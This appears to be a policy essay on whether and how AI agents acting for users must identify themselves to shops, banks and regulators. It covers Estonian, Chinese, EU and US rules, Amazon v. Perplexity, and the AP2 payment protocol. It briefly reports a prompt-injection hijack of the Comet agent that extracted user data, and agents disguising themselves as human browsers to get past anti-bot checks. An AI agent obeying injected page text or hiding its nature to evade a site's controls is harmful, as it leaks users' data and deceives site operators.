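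An older federal rule comes closer to requiring the principal's name. Callers who use an artificial or recorded voice must begin by identifying the business, individual or other entity responsible for the call. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. If Ruth's agent rang the bookshop to ask whether the paperback was in stock, it might have to begin by naming her, or perhaps the agent's operator, since it isn't obvious which of them is responsible. Regulators wrote the rule for recorded sales pitches, and it fits a conversation awkwardly. But if it applies, the agent would have to tell the shop more by telephone than through its website.

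### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has gone furthest towards giving an official identity to agents that act for private citizens, though its plan has changed a good deal since it was announced. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal said that Estonia would be the first country to give AI agents a "personal identification code", like the one every resident has. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reports that people could set limits on an agent, such as allowing it only to view data or prepare a payment. The plan then covered agents acting for companies and organisations as well as individuals, according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*.

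By September the officials in charge had dropped the plan to give agents personal identification codes. In ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, Anni Lehari, who leads the state's €1 million project on agents, described the June announcement as a communications tactic. She warned against attaching a risky technology to the code because public trust in it is fragile. She considered it essential that services could link an agent to the person it acts for, who would remain responsible.

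The resulting bill lets a person register an additional "agent code". A central database would show which agent acts on whose behalf, so that public and private services could tell the person from the software. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* reports that companies can't register agents at first, and that each person may have only one. The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, stressed the law would not require anyone to register an agent or any service to accept one.

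The bill addresses a real problem. One user of Estonia's e-services already has Claude deal with the tax authority and manage his bank accounts, and he only occasionally enters a security code himself. As at Ruth's bank, only his login is visible to the services.

Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, objects that registering agents achieves nothing unless they can authenticate themselves securely. Estonians use ID cards and PIN codes for this, and he fears that a weaker tool for agents would lower the security of the whole system. This is a strong objection, because a code that anyone can copy into a request proves no more than a browser's User-Agent string. The plan is still at an early stage, and Vahtras replied that engineers were working on the technology in parallel and that the law would do no harm if they failed.

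The consultation lasted 12 days (Äripäev, *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit*, 2026), and no ministry endorsed the bill by the deadline. The cabinet nevertheless approved it on 12 November as an amendment to the Public Information Act (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). It still needs approval from parliament, the Riigikogu.

For Ruth, a single code would work well at the tax office, which has to know who she is. But private services could use the same code to link her errands, and the medical site and the bookshop could look up whose agent it was in the database. With only one agent per person, she couldn't keep her errands apart by using several. Estonia still has time to choose pairwise codes, which would give her agent a different code at each private service.

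### China's standards and registration plans

China's identity codes for agents come from GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven national documents released in June. *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, explains how the codes work. An agent's owner applies to a registration service, which verifies the agent, opens an account for it, and issues a unique code and credentials. The service can later suspend or revoke them. Two agents have to authenticate each other before they work together, and the credentials also determine what an agent may access.

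The ministry writes that agents "shall" do this, but the documents are guidance that companies can ignore. The national standards body plans to make the parts on identity codes mandatory once pilots have produced enough feedback, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European industry, gives no date but warns that every agent operating in China may then need a code. A mandatory code would identify the agent, but the ministry's explanation doesn't require an agent to tell its counterparties the user's name.

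Guidelines that the Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities issued in May (Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026)) also propose exploring a registration platform for agents. In the translation carried by Coinlive, the platform would manage agents' digital identities and support searches for details such as who developed an agent and how it is deployed. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the guidelines also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so a medical agent might face binding rules before one that buys books. These plans are separate from the two-agency system described earlier.

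China already has some binding rules that apply to agents, though legislators didn't write them for agents. Since January 2023, companies whose AI imitates human conversation or writing have had to label its output clearly if it could confuse or mislead the public. Under the same regulation, they must verify users' real identities, for instance by phone or ID number, and must not let unverified users publish information. A Chinese operator may therefore hold Ruth's verified identity even if her agent has no code, but the regulation doesn't require the operator to tell the bookshop who she is.

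### The American call for "birth certificates"

In August 2026, Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system that includes AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a digital birth certificate and reports that his office planned to begin pilots in the fall.

Cossa was talking about the government's own systems, though headlines could give the impression that American intelligence wants to register everybody's agents. He was concerned that agencies used to give each user as little access as possible and now give agents everything they need to work independently, without a shared way to establish which agent is which. An employer has good reason to identify the software on its own network. His proposal creates no duty for Ruth, her operator or the bookshop, and it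 offers little support for a general ID requirement.

### When the law protects a pseudonym

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a specified purpose. The Court of Justice applied this rule strictly in January 2025, in a case about SNCF Connect, a French railway company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket. The court held that the company didn't need a customer's title to sell train travel and could address everyone neutrally.

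A bookshop that demanded the legal name behind every agent would have to show that it needed the name. It needs a name and address to deliver a paperback, but for an e-book that Ruth has already paid for, it would need another reason, such as preventing a particular kind of fraud. If a code for the agent were enough to prevent that fraud, the shop would find it hard to justify asking for the name. The maximum fine for breaking this principle is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

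The GDPR can also apply to the code. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that a changing internet address can be personal data for a website if the site has legal means, such as going through the authorities, to find out who used it. The same reasoning probably covers the code if a registry can link it to Ruth. The bookshop would then have to justify collecting the code and delete it when the shop no longer needs it. Identity escrow makes the GDPR more likely to apply, because it is designed to let someone lawfully trace the code to a name.

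A government can require identification despite the principle of data minimisation. A bank can ask who Ruth is because of its KYC duties, and a future law on agents could give shops a similar basis. But the GDPR requires any such law to be proportionate to a legitimate aim, and a rule that exposed every reader of a medical site would be hard to defend. Some members of an online support group could also infer Ruth's illness from her presence there, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. This is another reason to doubt that the Commission's guidelines require her agent to name her there.

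The EU's digital identity regulation protects pseudonyms more directly. As amended in 2024, it forbids general bans on pseudonyms that users choose themselves, except where a specific law requires identification. Services that accept the new identity wallets must register what data they intend to request, may not ask for more, and may not refuse a pseudonym where no law requires them to identify the user. Ruth could therefore show the bookshop a pseudonym from her wallet. But most small shops don't have to accept the wallet, and a shop that accepts her pseudonym could still refuse her agent, because the right to use a pseudonym doesn't include a right to send an agent.

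German law goes further and requires online services to let people use and pay for them anonymously or under a pseudonym, as far as this is technically possible and reasonable. In January 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this rule to Facebook, which had locked out users who wouldn't show their real names. The court ruled that they could use pseudonyms with other users but that Facebook could require their real names when they registered. Like South Korea's real-name rule, this is identity binding without public disclosure. The contracts in the case dated from before the GDPR took effect, so the court didn't decide whether the German rule is compatible with it.

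### Buying the paperback in three places

Suppose Ruth lives in an EU country, in California or in China, and has her agent buy the $14 paperback from a local online shop.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No employee reads the order | Probably no duty to tell the shop anything about the agent | No duty, since the agent deceives nobody | No general duty; an identity code is voluntary |
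| An employee emails a question and the agent answers | It must say that it is an AI and, in the Commission's view, for whom it acts | Still no duty unless the agent is deceiving the shop | The operator must label the reply if it could mislead people about who wrote it |
| The shop asks for Ruth's legal name | It needs a purpose, such as delivery | A large company needs a similar justification under state privacy law | The law limits collection to the minimum needed, but her phone number is already registered in her real name |
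| Who is mainly responsible for disclosing the AI | The operator | Whoever uses a bot to deceive | The operator |

If nothing unusual happens, the law in all three places lets the agent buy the book without telling the shop that it is an AI. The shop will learn Ruth's name from the delivery address but may never learn that an AI placed the order, which is almost the opposite of what most of these laws are meant to achieve. Once an employee sends an email, what the law requires changes a lot in the EU but very little in California.

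A shop can ask for more in its terms of use than governments require. Amazon has gone to court over an AI shopping agent that it accuses of passing as an ordinary browser.

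## Would optional identification remain optional?

The law leaves most decisions about identification to the companies that build agents and the websites that receive them. A user like Ruth has little say, because her operator decides what her agent's requests contain. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined, among other things, what the developers of 30 widely used agents had decided about identification by the end of 2025.

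### What agents disclose now

The researchers first used language models to generate a list of 95 candidates. They kept 30 general-purpose agents that could work with little supervision, that the public could use without programming skills, and that were popular or came from a major company. Twelve were chat assistants, five worked mainly in a browser or directly on the user's device, and 13 automated tasks for businesses. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields of information about each agent, and a colleague checked every entry. They relied on public documents, demonstrations and corrections from the developers, though only four developers offered substantive comments.

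| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable User-Agent string and network addresses, which websites can check | 7 |
| Use a Chrome-like User-Agent string and a home or local address, as a human visitor would | 6 |
| Sign their web requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| No clear statement on how they treat websites' access rules and anti-bot puzzles | 16 |

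The other nine agents don't necessarily disclose by default. Staufer and colleagues don't say how many do, and business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customers who deploy their agents. The researchers also didn't send any agent to a website to see what the site received, so their counts reflect what companies have documented and could miss an agent that identifies itself without its company documenting it.

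Some of the six agents that look like human visitors may not be trying to deceive anyone. An agent that runs in a Chromium browser on Ruth's laptop will show a Chrome-like user-agent string and her home IP address unless its developer changes something. But one developer, Browser Use, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

The largest websites can still detect some agents that don't identify themselves, although Staufer concludes in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer tell human visitors from agents and scrapers. Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent from Meta, 12 days after its launch in September 2026, while complaining that Muse didn't identify itself. A small bookshop would find such an agent much harder to detect.

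Traffic counts also miss agents that pass for people, and the counts often come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI firms for access, found that AI bots made roughly one in 31 visits to its customers' sites at the end of 2025, up from one in 200 at the start of the year. Many of those bots were collecting text rather than carrying out tasks for users. Cloudflare, which reported the surge in agent requests mentioned earlier, sells bot protection. Demand for personal agents is growing. Meta's Muse became the most popular free app in Apple's US store within about a week, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. But people still mostly use such agents to research products, then make the purchases themselves (The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail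 site* (2026)).

### How silence becomes expensive

Identification could stop being optional even if no law or website required it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. If proof costs nothing, the best sellers provide it. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stay silent, so the best of those provide proof too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only the worst sellers stay silent.

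The law professor Scott Peppet applied the idea to personal data in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). Insurers, for example, offer discounts to drivers who agree to be monitored. As careful drivers accept, refusing starts to look like an admission of bad driving. Peppet concluded that giving people control over their data may not protect their privacy, because they will come under pressure to disclose the data.

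A simple model shows how this could happen with agents. Suppose a bookshop's expected cost per order from fraud, complaints and server time varies by agent, spread evenly between 0 and 100 cents. When an agent identifies itself, the shop learns that agent's expected cost and charges it exactly that amount. The shop can't tell the other agents apart, so it charges each of them the average cost for their group.

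If no agent identifies itself, the charge is 50 cents, so anyone whose agent costs less than that can save money by identifying it. Once they have all done so, the remaining unidentified agents cost between 50 and 100 cents, and the charge rises to 75 cents. Anyone whose agent costs less than 75 cents then has the same reason to identify it, which raises the charge to 87.5 cents, and this continues until nearly every agent is identified.

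Now suppose that identification also costs each user 20 cents' worth of privacy. Let *t* be the cost at which a user is indifferent between identifying the agent and staying silent. The silent agents then cost between *t* and 100, so the shop charges them (*t* + 100)/2. At the point of indifference,

*t* + 20 = (*t* + 100)/2

which gives *t* = 60. Agents that cost less than 60 cents identify themselves, and the shop charges the rest 80. More generally, if the privacy cost is *k*, the cutoff is 100 − 2*k* and the charge for silence is 100 − *k*. Unravelling therefore never starts if *k* is 50 or more.

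Most users in this example would be better off if agents had no way to identify themselves:

| Agent's cost to the shop | User's cost before identification exists | User's cost afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 30 (a charge of 10 and 20 in lost privacy) | 20 better |
| 40 | 50 | 60 (a charge of 40 and 20 in lost privacy) | 10 worse |
| 90 | 50 | 80 (silent) | 30 worse |

Only users whose agents cost less than 30 cents gain. The other 70% lose, including many who chose to identify their agents. The shop takes in the same amount as before, so no gain to the shop makes up for the average user's loss of 12 cents. In practice, charging agents what they cost would offset some of this loss by giving careless operators a reason to improve.

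People with strong reasons for privacy do worst. Suppose Ruth's agent costs the shop 10 cents, but she is buying books about her illness and would lose 90 cents' worth of privacy by identifying it. She leaves it unidentified and pays 80 cents, eight times what it costs the shop, because the shop can't distinguish her agent from those that cause trouble.

She pays less to stay silent if more people do so for reasons unrelated to cost. If one user in five would never identify an agent, the charge falls from 80 cents to about 66. If half would never do so, it falls to about 57. People who decline to identify their agents, even those with nothing to hide, therefore protect those who need to stay anonymous.

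The shop may also refuse silent agents altogether. Suppose it charges everyone the same price and earns 70 cents on each order before these costs. When agents cost 50 cents on average, serving them all was profitable. Once the silent ones cost 80 cents on average, the shop loses an average of 10 cents on their orders, so it has a reason to turn them away. Ruth's agent then can't buy the book at any price, though the shop would have made 60 cents on her order.

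### When unravelling might not happen

The model assumes that the shop can use identification to predict how much an agent will cost to serve. A newly created pseudonym is almost useless for this, and an operator's signature shows at most how the operator's customers behave on average. Even a verified name helps little if the shop has never dealt with that person. If identified agents are no cheaper to serve, the shop has no reason to offer them better terms.

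Identification is optional only if agents can also decline to identify themselves. When only one agent in 30 signs its requests, a missing signature reveals little about the other 29. That could change quickly if a few large operators began signing their agents' requests.

The shop must also be able to recognise an undeclared agent as an agent. If it looks like a person, the shop can't charge it more without charging human customers more too.

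Buyers in experiments are often less suspicious than the theory assumes. In a laboratory disclosure game run by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), players who received no information didn't lower their estimates enough, and players who held bad information withheld it more often than the theory predicts. A large shop is less likely to be too trusting, because its fraud software can calculate how much money it has lost on customers who withheld information.

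The model also assumes that a well-behaved agent gets better terms by identifying itself. This assumption failed in the most important legal dispute over agent identification so far, because the operator expected its agent to be blocked if it identified itself.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI search company Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer, much like Google Chrome, but includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

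Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. In August it asked Perplexity to make the agent act transparently, as Amazon's terms require of all agents. Perplexity refused, and Amazon then put up a technical barrier. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of trying to conceal the agent by presenting Comet as Google Chrome. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the User-Agent string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

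Amazon wanted a string showing that the user had activated an AI agent. It didn't need the user's name, because customers were already signed in to their accounts. But the string would have let Amazon block the Assistant, and Amazon had already told Perplexity to stay away. Omitting the string therefore protected Perplexity's access to the store much more than its users' privacy.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Both restrict access to computers without permission. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found that Comet probably broke both laws because it lacked Amazon's authorisation, regardless of any permission from its users (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)). Her order required Perplexity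 to stop entering password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data (NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*). The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it during the appeal.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) focused on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, which means a person or company, and the Assistant is only a tool. The user's browser contacted Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent back instructions. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to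 win against Perplexity under either law.

Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Power Ventures combined people's social media accounts. Smith replied that the earlier judges had assumed access without analysing it. He also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. He warned that, on Amazon's reading, customers who used the Assistant could face criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

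The court went no further than the question of access, so it didn't decide whether a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal. Perplexity had claimed in a blog post that a user's agent "has exactly the same permissions you have" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*), but the ruling doesn't establish this. It also leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds and whether greater control over the Assistant would count as access.

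According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a data company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. hiQ won a CFAA ruling from the Ninth Circuit in 2022, but later that year a lower court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

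Contract claims could also affect Ruth, since she agreed to the shop's terms. Amazon's pop-up to Muse users warned that an unauthorised agent breached conditions "to which our customers have agreed". In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could take on serious legal risk without realising it if they had to check every site's terms before using an agent.

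As a side effect, the ruling also gives operators a reason to run agents inside the user's own browser, where websites have the most trouble telling them from people. Cooley's later analysis, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, notes that agents carry more legal risk if they don't route their traffic through the user's computer.

No court has yet given a final judgment on whether Perplexity broke the law. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December, a judge dismissed parts of the new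 complaint but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

### Security or keeping out rivals?

Amazon argues that apps which buy things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Security is a good reason for them to operate openly. Researchers found in 2025 that hidden instructions on webpages could hijack Comet and extract data from other services its users had connected. A shop that knows when an agent is placing an order can ask the customer to confirm unusual purchases and look for a common cause when many orders go wrong at once. Amazon also says that Meta's Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says it keeps these in secure storage, where the agent can use them without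 seeing them.

Perplexity believes Amazon's real aim is to protect its advertising, which brought in $68.6 billion in 2025. "AI agents don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising," its lawyers wrote in a filing quoted in Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026). Amazon denied that missed advertising was its concern and said its reputation would suffer if customers using Comet missed out on cheaper products, faster delivery and recommendations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that backed Perplexity's reading of the law in court, objects more generally that large companies often use the anti-hacking law to bully newcomers.

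Amazon's evidence for its security argument was thin. Perplexity told the court that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon. The judges also found the supposed damage to Amazon's reputation rather abstract, since customers had chosen to use the Assistant. But they were ruling on a preliminary record, and Amazon may produce better evidence later.

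The breadth of Amazon's ban also suggests that security may not be its main concern. A company worried mainly about security could publish requirements for agents, such as asking the customer before each purchase, and admit those that met them. Amazon instead prohibits other companies' automated shopping tools while it develops its own, although its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April that it was talking to agent companies about a better arrangement. Amazon's own tool for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out, and Amazon can fairly reply that it asks Meta to do the same. But its tool can shop at a brand's site until the brand objects, whereas Amazon wants outside agents to get its agreement first.

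Amazon probably has both motives, and shops are generally free to choose their business partners for commercial reasons. But this freedom weakens the case for making agents identify themselves to shops. Operators will be reluctant to label their agents honestly if a large shop can use the labels to exclude competitors, so smaller shops that only want to prevent fraud will get less information.

### Keeping the choice real

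Agents that identify themselves need some protection against exclusion. European payment law offers a precedent. Budgeting apps used to log in to bank accounts with their customers' passwords, so banks often couldn't tell an app from its user. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, licensed companies must identify themselves to the bank, and the bank must let them access a customer's account if the customer consents. The bank may deny access only for objective reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent use, and it must report those reasons to the regulator.

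Something similar could work for the largest online shops. An agent's operator would identify itself and meet published security requirements, and the shop could then refuse the agent only with evidence of a specific problem. This resembles the standard that Pattison and colleagues propose for platforms, but with a regulator to enforce it. A small bookshop could reasonably be allowed to refuse all agents, because Ruth can easily buy the paperback elsewhere. But licensing every operator as strictly as a payment company would be excessive and keep out people who run their own agents.

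Undeclared agents need a different rule, which could be based on laws about cash. New York City requires most shops to accept cash, partly to help people without bank accounts. Shops may not charge cash customers more, but they may refuse notes above $20. A similar law for agents could require large services to accept undeclared agents for small purchases and ordinary reading, on the same terms as everyone else, while letting the services limit how many requests each visitor makes. In the model, banning both refusal and surcharges returns everyone to the original charge of 50 cents. Ruth would pay 50 cents instead of 80, but careful users would again subsidise reckless ones.

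Goldman explains that such rules are hard to get right because websites need the power to turn visitors away to stop attacks, but will also claim more of that power than they need. A service under attack can't wait for a regulator's approval, so the law would have to let it block agents immediately and justify the decision afterwards. Even then, Ruth might not know why her order failed, so auditors would need to place paired test orders like those that can expose price discrimination.

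Better proofs could remove much of the need for these rules. If an anonymous token gave the bookshop the same information about an agent's likely cost and reduced the loss of privacy from 20 cents to 2, agents that cost less than 96 cents would identify themselves. Unravelling would be almost complete, but the average loss would fall from 12 cents to about 2. If the token exposed Ruth no more than anyone else, her total cost would be 12 cents, including her loss of privacy.

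This works only if the shop treats the token as well as it treats a name. If it gives better terms to customers who also reveal their names, unravelling can start again among token holders, and those who withhold their names will look like the worst risks. The law could require services to accept the least revealing proof that meets their need, and to justify any difference in treatment by a measurable difference in cost. The EU already bars services from refusing a wallet pseudonym without a legal reason, but that rule doesn't cover discounts.

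If proofs were cheap, nearly everyone would identify themselves, and the charge for unidentified agents would rise to 98 cents. Anyone who couldn't get a proof would have to pay it, even a hobbyist whose agent costs the shop almost nothing. For hobbyists to avoid the charge, issuers would have to give tokens to people who run their own agents, not just to customers of large operators.

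## When should a bank know who is behind an agent?

Unlike a bookshop, a bank can't choose whether to ask who its customers are. Under the rules that implement the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must collect a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens an account. According to eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, it must then verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer really is. It keeps the details until five years after the account closes.

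Many other countries have similar laws because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under its Recommendation 10, governments should ban anonymous accounts and make banks identify customers from reliable, independent sources, find out who ultimately owns or controls an account, and watch for transactions that don't fit the customer. The standards aren't binding law, but the FATF can put a country that ignores them on a public list of high-risk jurisdictions.

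These rules don't make Ruth prove who she is every time she pays someone. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, explains that an existing account holder doesn't count as a new customer if the bank reasonably believes it knows her identity. So when an agent asks to move $9,000 out of Ruth's account, the bank already has the name it needs. But it doesn't know whether Ruth authorised this agent to make this payment, and it couldn't find out by checking her passport again.

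An interpretive note to FATF's Recommendation 10 says that a bank should identify anyone who acts for a customer and verify that the customer authorised them. The note fits a son with power of attorney, but an AI agent isn't a person. A bank could treat the agent as Ruth's tool and have nobody else to identify. It could also treat the operator as acting for her, and would then have to identify that company. The second reading would make an operator's signature, which is otherwise voluntary, close to a legal requirement at banks.

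### Four ways an agent can handle money

| What the agent does | Who must know the principal | Who need not |
|---|---|---|
| Pays from Ruth's bank account | Her bank, which already does | The agent's operator |
| Opens a new account for her | The bank, before it opens the account | The agent's operator |
| Buys a paperback with her card | The card issuer | The bookshop, unless it has to deliver the book to her |
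| Pays from a digital wallet that no company controls | Nobody, until the money reaches a regulated firm | The recipient |

If an agent opens an account on behalf of another person, the FFIEC's manual requires the bank to identify that person. The regulators were thinking of human agents, but the rule works well for software too. The person the software acts for is the customer, and the software doesn't need a legal identity of its own.

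The bank still has good reason to insist that Ruth do the identity check herself. FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* describes criminals who merged stolen identity documents with suspects' own details and used these "hybrid" identities to open accounts and get past facial recognition. If honest customers routinely let software submit their photographs and documents, a bank could no longer treat such submissions as a warning sign.

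The bank also can't just take the operator's word that it has checked Ruth's passport. The US rule lets a bank rely on another institution's checks only if that institution has a federal financial regulator and certifies its anti-money-laundering programme every year. AI companies generally don't qualify. A bank may hire an outside firm to check identities, as some do with car dealers who arrange loans, but the bank remains responsible for mistakes.

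Companies run only by AIs would be harder to identify. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed creating such companies and that a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July. When a bank can't verify a company from its documents, the US rule directs it to the individuals with authority or control over the account. A company run entirely by software might have no such individuals, so the bank would have to look to its owners.

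A shop that takes cards usually has no duty to find out who is paying. Even if the agent hides the buyer from the shop with a single-use card, as *Private Again* suggests, the card issuer still knows who she is, so a court could trace the purchase if it turned out to be part of a fraud. This gives Ruth much of what identity escrow is meant to provide, without a new registry. Some merchants do have to ask for names. American businesses must report anyone who pays them more than $10,000 in cash, and Singapore regulates dealers in precious stones and metals. In March, its Ministry of Law forwarded FATF's warnings about AI to those dealers (*FATF Publications*, 2026). These duties depend on the goods, the sum or the means of payment, and they apply whether or not an agent makes the purchase.

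The main gap in customer identity checks is digital currency. Whoever holds the private key to a self-hosted wallet controls the money in it, and software can create such a key in a fraction of a second without giving anyone a name. The compliance firm 21 Analytics explains that direct transfers between these wallets usually fall outside customer checks because there is no intermediary to do the checking. In a 2026 FATF survey, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated such transfers high-risk.

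Governments therefore concentrate on the points where money passes through a regulated firm, such as an exchange that turns coins into dollars. FATF also wants the issuers of stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency, to be able to freeze them. It advises firms that can't meet its standards to stay away from "decentralised finance", in which programs on a blockchain replace the intermediary. This strategy works better against human criminals than against agents, because a criminal eventually wants ordinary money for expenses such as rent, while an agent can spend its coins directly on computing power without using an exchange.

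Hadfield and colleagues worry that tight restrictions on agents in the ordinary payment system would push them towards cryptocurrency. They suggest that AI companies train agents not to use it unless a human explicitly tells them to. That could restrain a commercial agent that starts accumulating money on its own, but not a criminal who runs a modified open model. Banks should still take the worry seriously, because a bank that makes things too difficult for honest agents may no longer be able to see what they do with their money.

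### The paperback, bought at 2 am

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Its designers began with cards and left instant bank transfers for later, so the paperback is a better example than the $9,000 transfer. Ruth tells her agent to buy the book from either of two shops, for no more than $20, by Friday. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out roughly this sequence:

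1. The agent turns her request into two permissions. The Checkout Mandate covers what it may buy. The Payment Mandate covers how it may pay, and can include a budget, a list of shops and a choice of card.
2. A confirmation screen shows Ruth these limits and she approves them. Ordinary code must run the screen, not a language model, so the agent can't alter what she sees. The signed permissions include the agent's public key, which stops other agents from using them.
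3. At 2 am one shop cuts the price to $14. It sends the agent a signed statement of the order.
4. The agent fills in both permissions for this exact order and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the shop's statement, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order.
5. The company that runs Ruth's digital wallet checks the Payment Mandate against her limits. It then releases a payment code that stands in for her card number.
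6. The agent gives the shop the code and the Checkout Mandate. The shop checks that the order is the one it offered and that Ruth's limits allow it. Its payment processor checks that the code is valid for this order.
7. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

If Ruth were awake, she could approve the final order herself. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a related shopping protocol, explains that the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds.

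| Party | Ruth's name | Her card | The agent | Her instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Usually, from her account | Which card to use, but not its number | Yes | All of it |
| Wallet company | Yes | Yes | Its key | The payment limits and the total, but not the title |
| Card network | Not needed | Yes | Its key, if the network checks the mandate | The same as the wallet company, if it checks |
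| Bookshop | For delivery | Only the code | Its key | The order and the limits that apply to it |
| Shop's payment processor | Not needed | The code | Its key | The total and perhaps the payment limits |

The wallet company knows Ruth's name and the shop knows which book she wants. Neither needs to know both, although the shop does need a delivery address. The hash alone wouldn't hide the title from the wallet company. A bookshop sells a limited number of books at published prices, so the company could hash every possible order until one matched. AP2 prevents this by requiring the shop to use a type of signature that contains a random number, so even identical orders have different hashes.

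The protocol also partly hides how much Ruth was willing to pay. Her $20 limit is in the Payment Mandate, which the bookshop doesn't need. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires agents to hide limits that don't apply to the purchase, and lets the confirmation screen add decoys so that nobody can count the hidden limits. But the shop's processor may see the $20 limit, and so may a large shop that processes its own payments. AP2 even allows one company to play every role, and that company would see everything in the table.

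Two other provisions weaken the proof that Ruth agreed. AP2 lets an agent provider on a trusted list sign her permissions in her place, which leaves the wallet company relying on the provider's assurance that she approved the limits. AP2 also forbids the agent to use one permission for several orders, but makes it optional for the wallet company to reject duplicates. That check should be compulsory, because a hijacked agent won't follow the rules.

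AP2 shows what an agent may do but not whose product it is. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* notes that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol can supply that information by adding a signature to the agent's web requests, much as Web Bot Auth does. Mastercard's Agent Pay instead gives each agent its own payment token. It also gets the customer's consent before payment, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard completes agentic transaction in Hong Kong*.

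### What changed in 2026

AP2 began to allow purchases like Ruth's, made while she slept, only this year. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that version 0.2 added payments without a human present. Google also handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Mastercard and Visa lead the alliance's payments group, and that people from Google, OpenAI and CVS Health lead a second group on how agents authenticate themselves. Rival firms therefore have a place to agree on one format, but they haven't done so yet.

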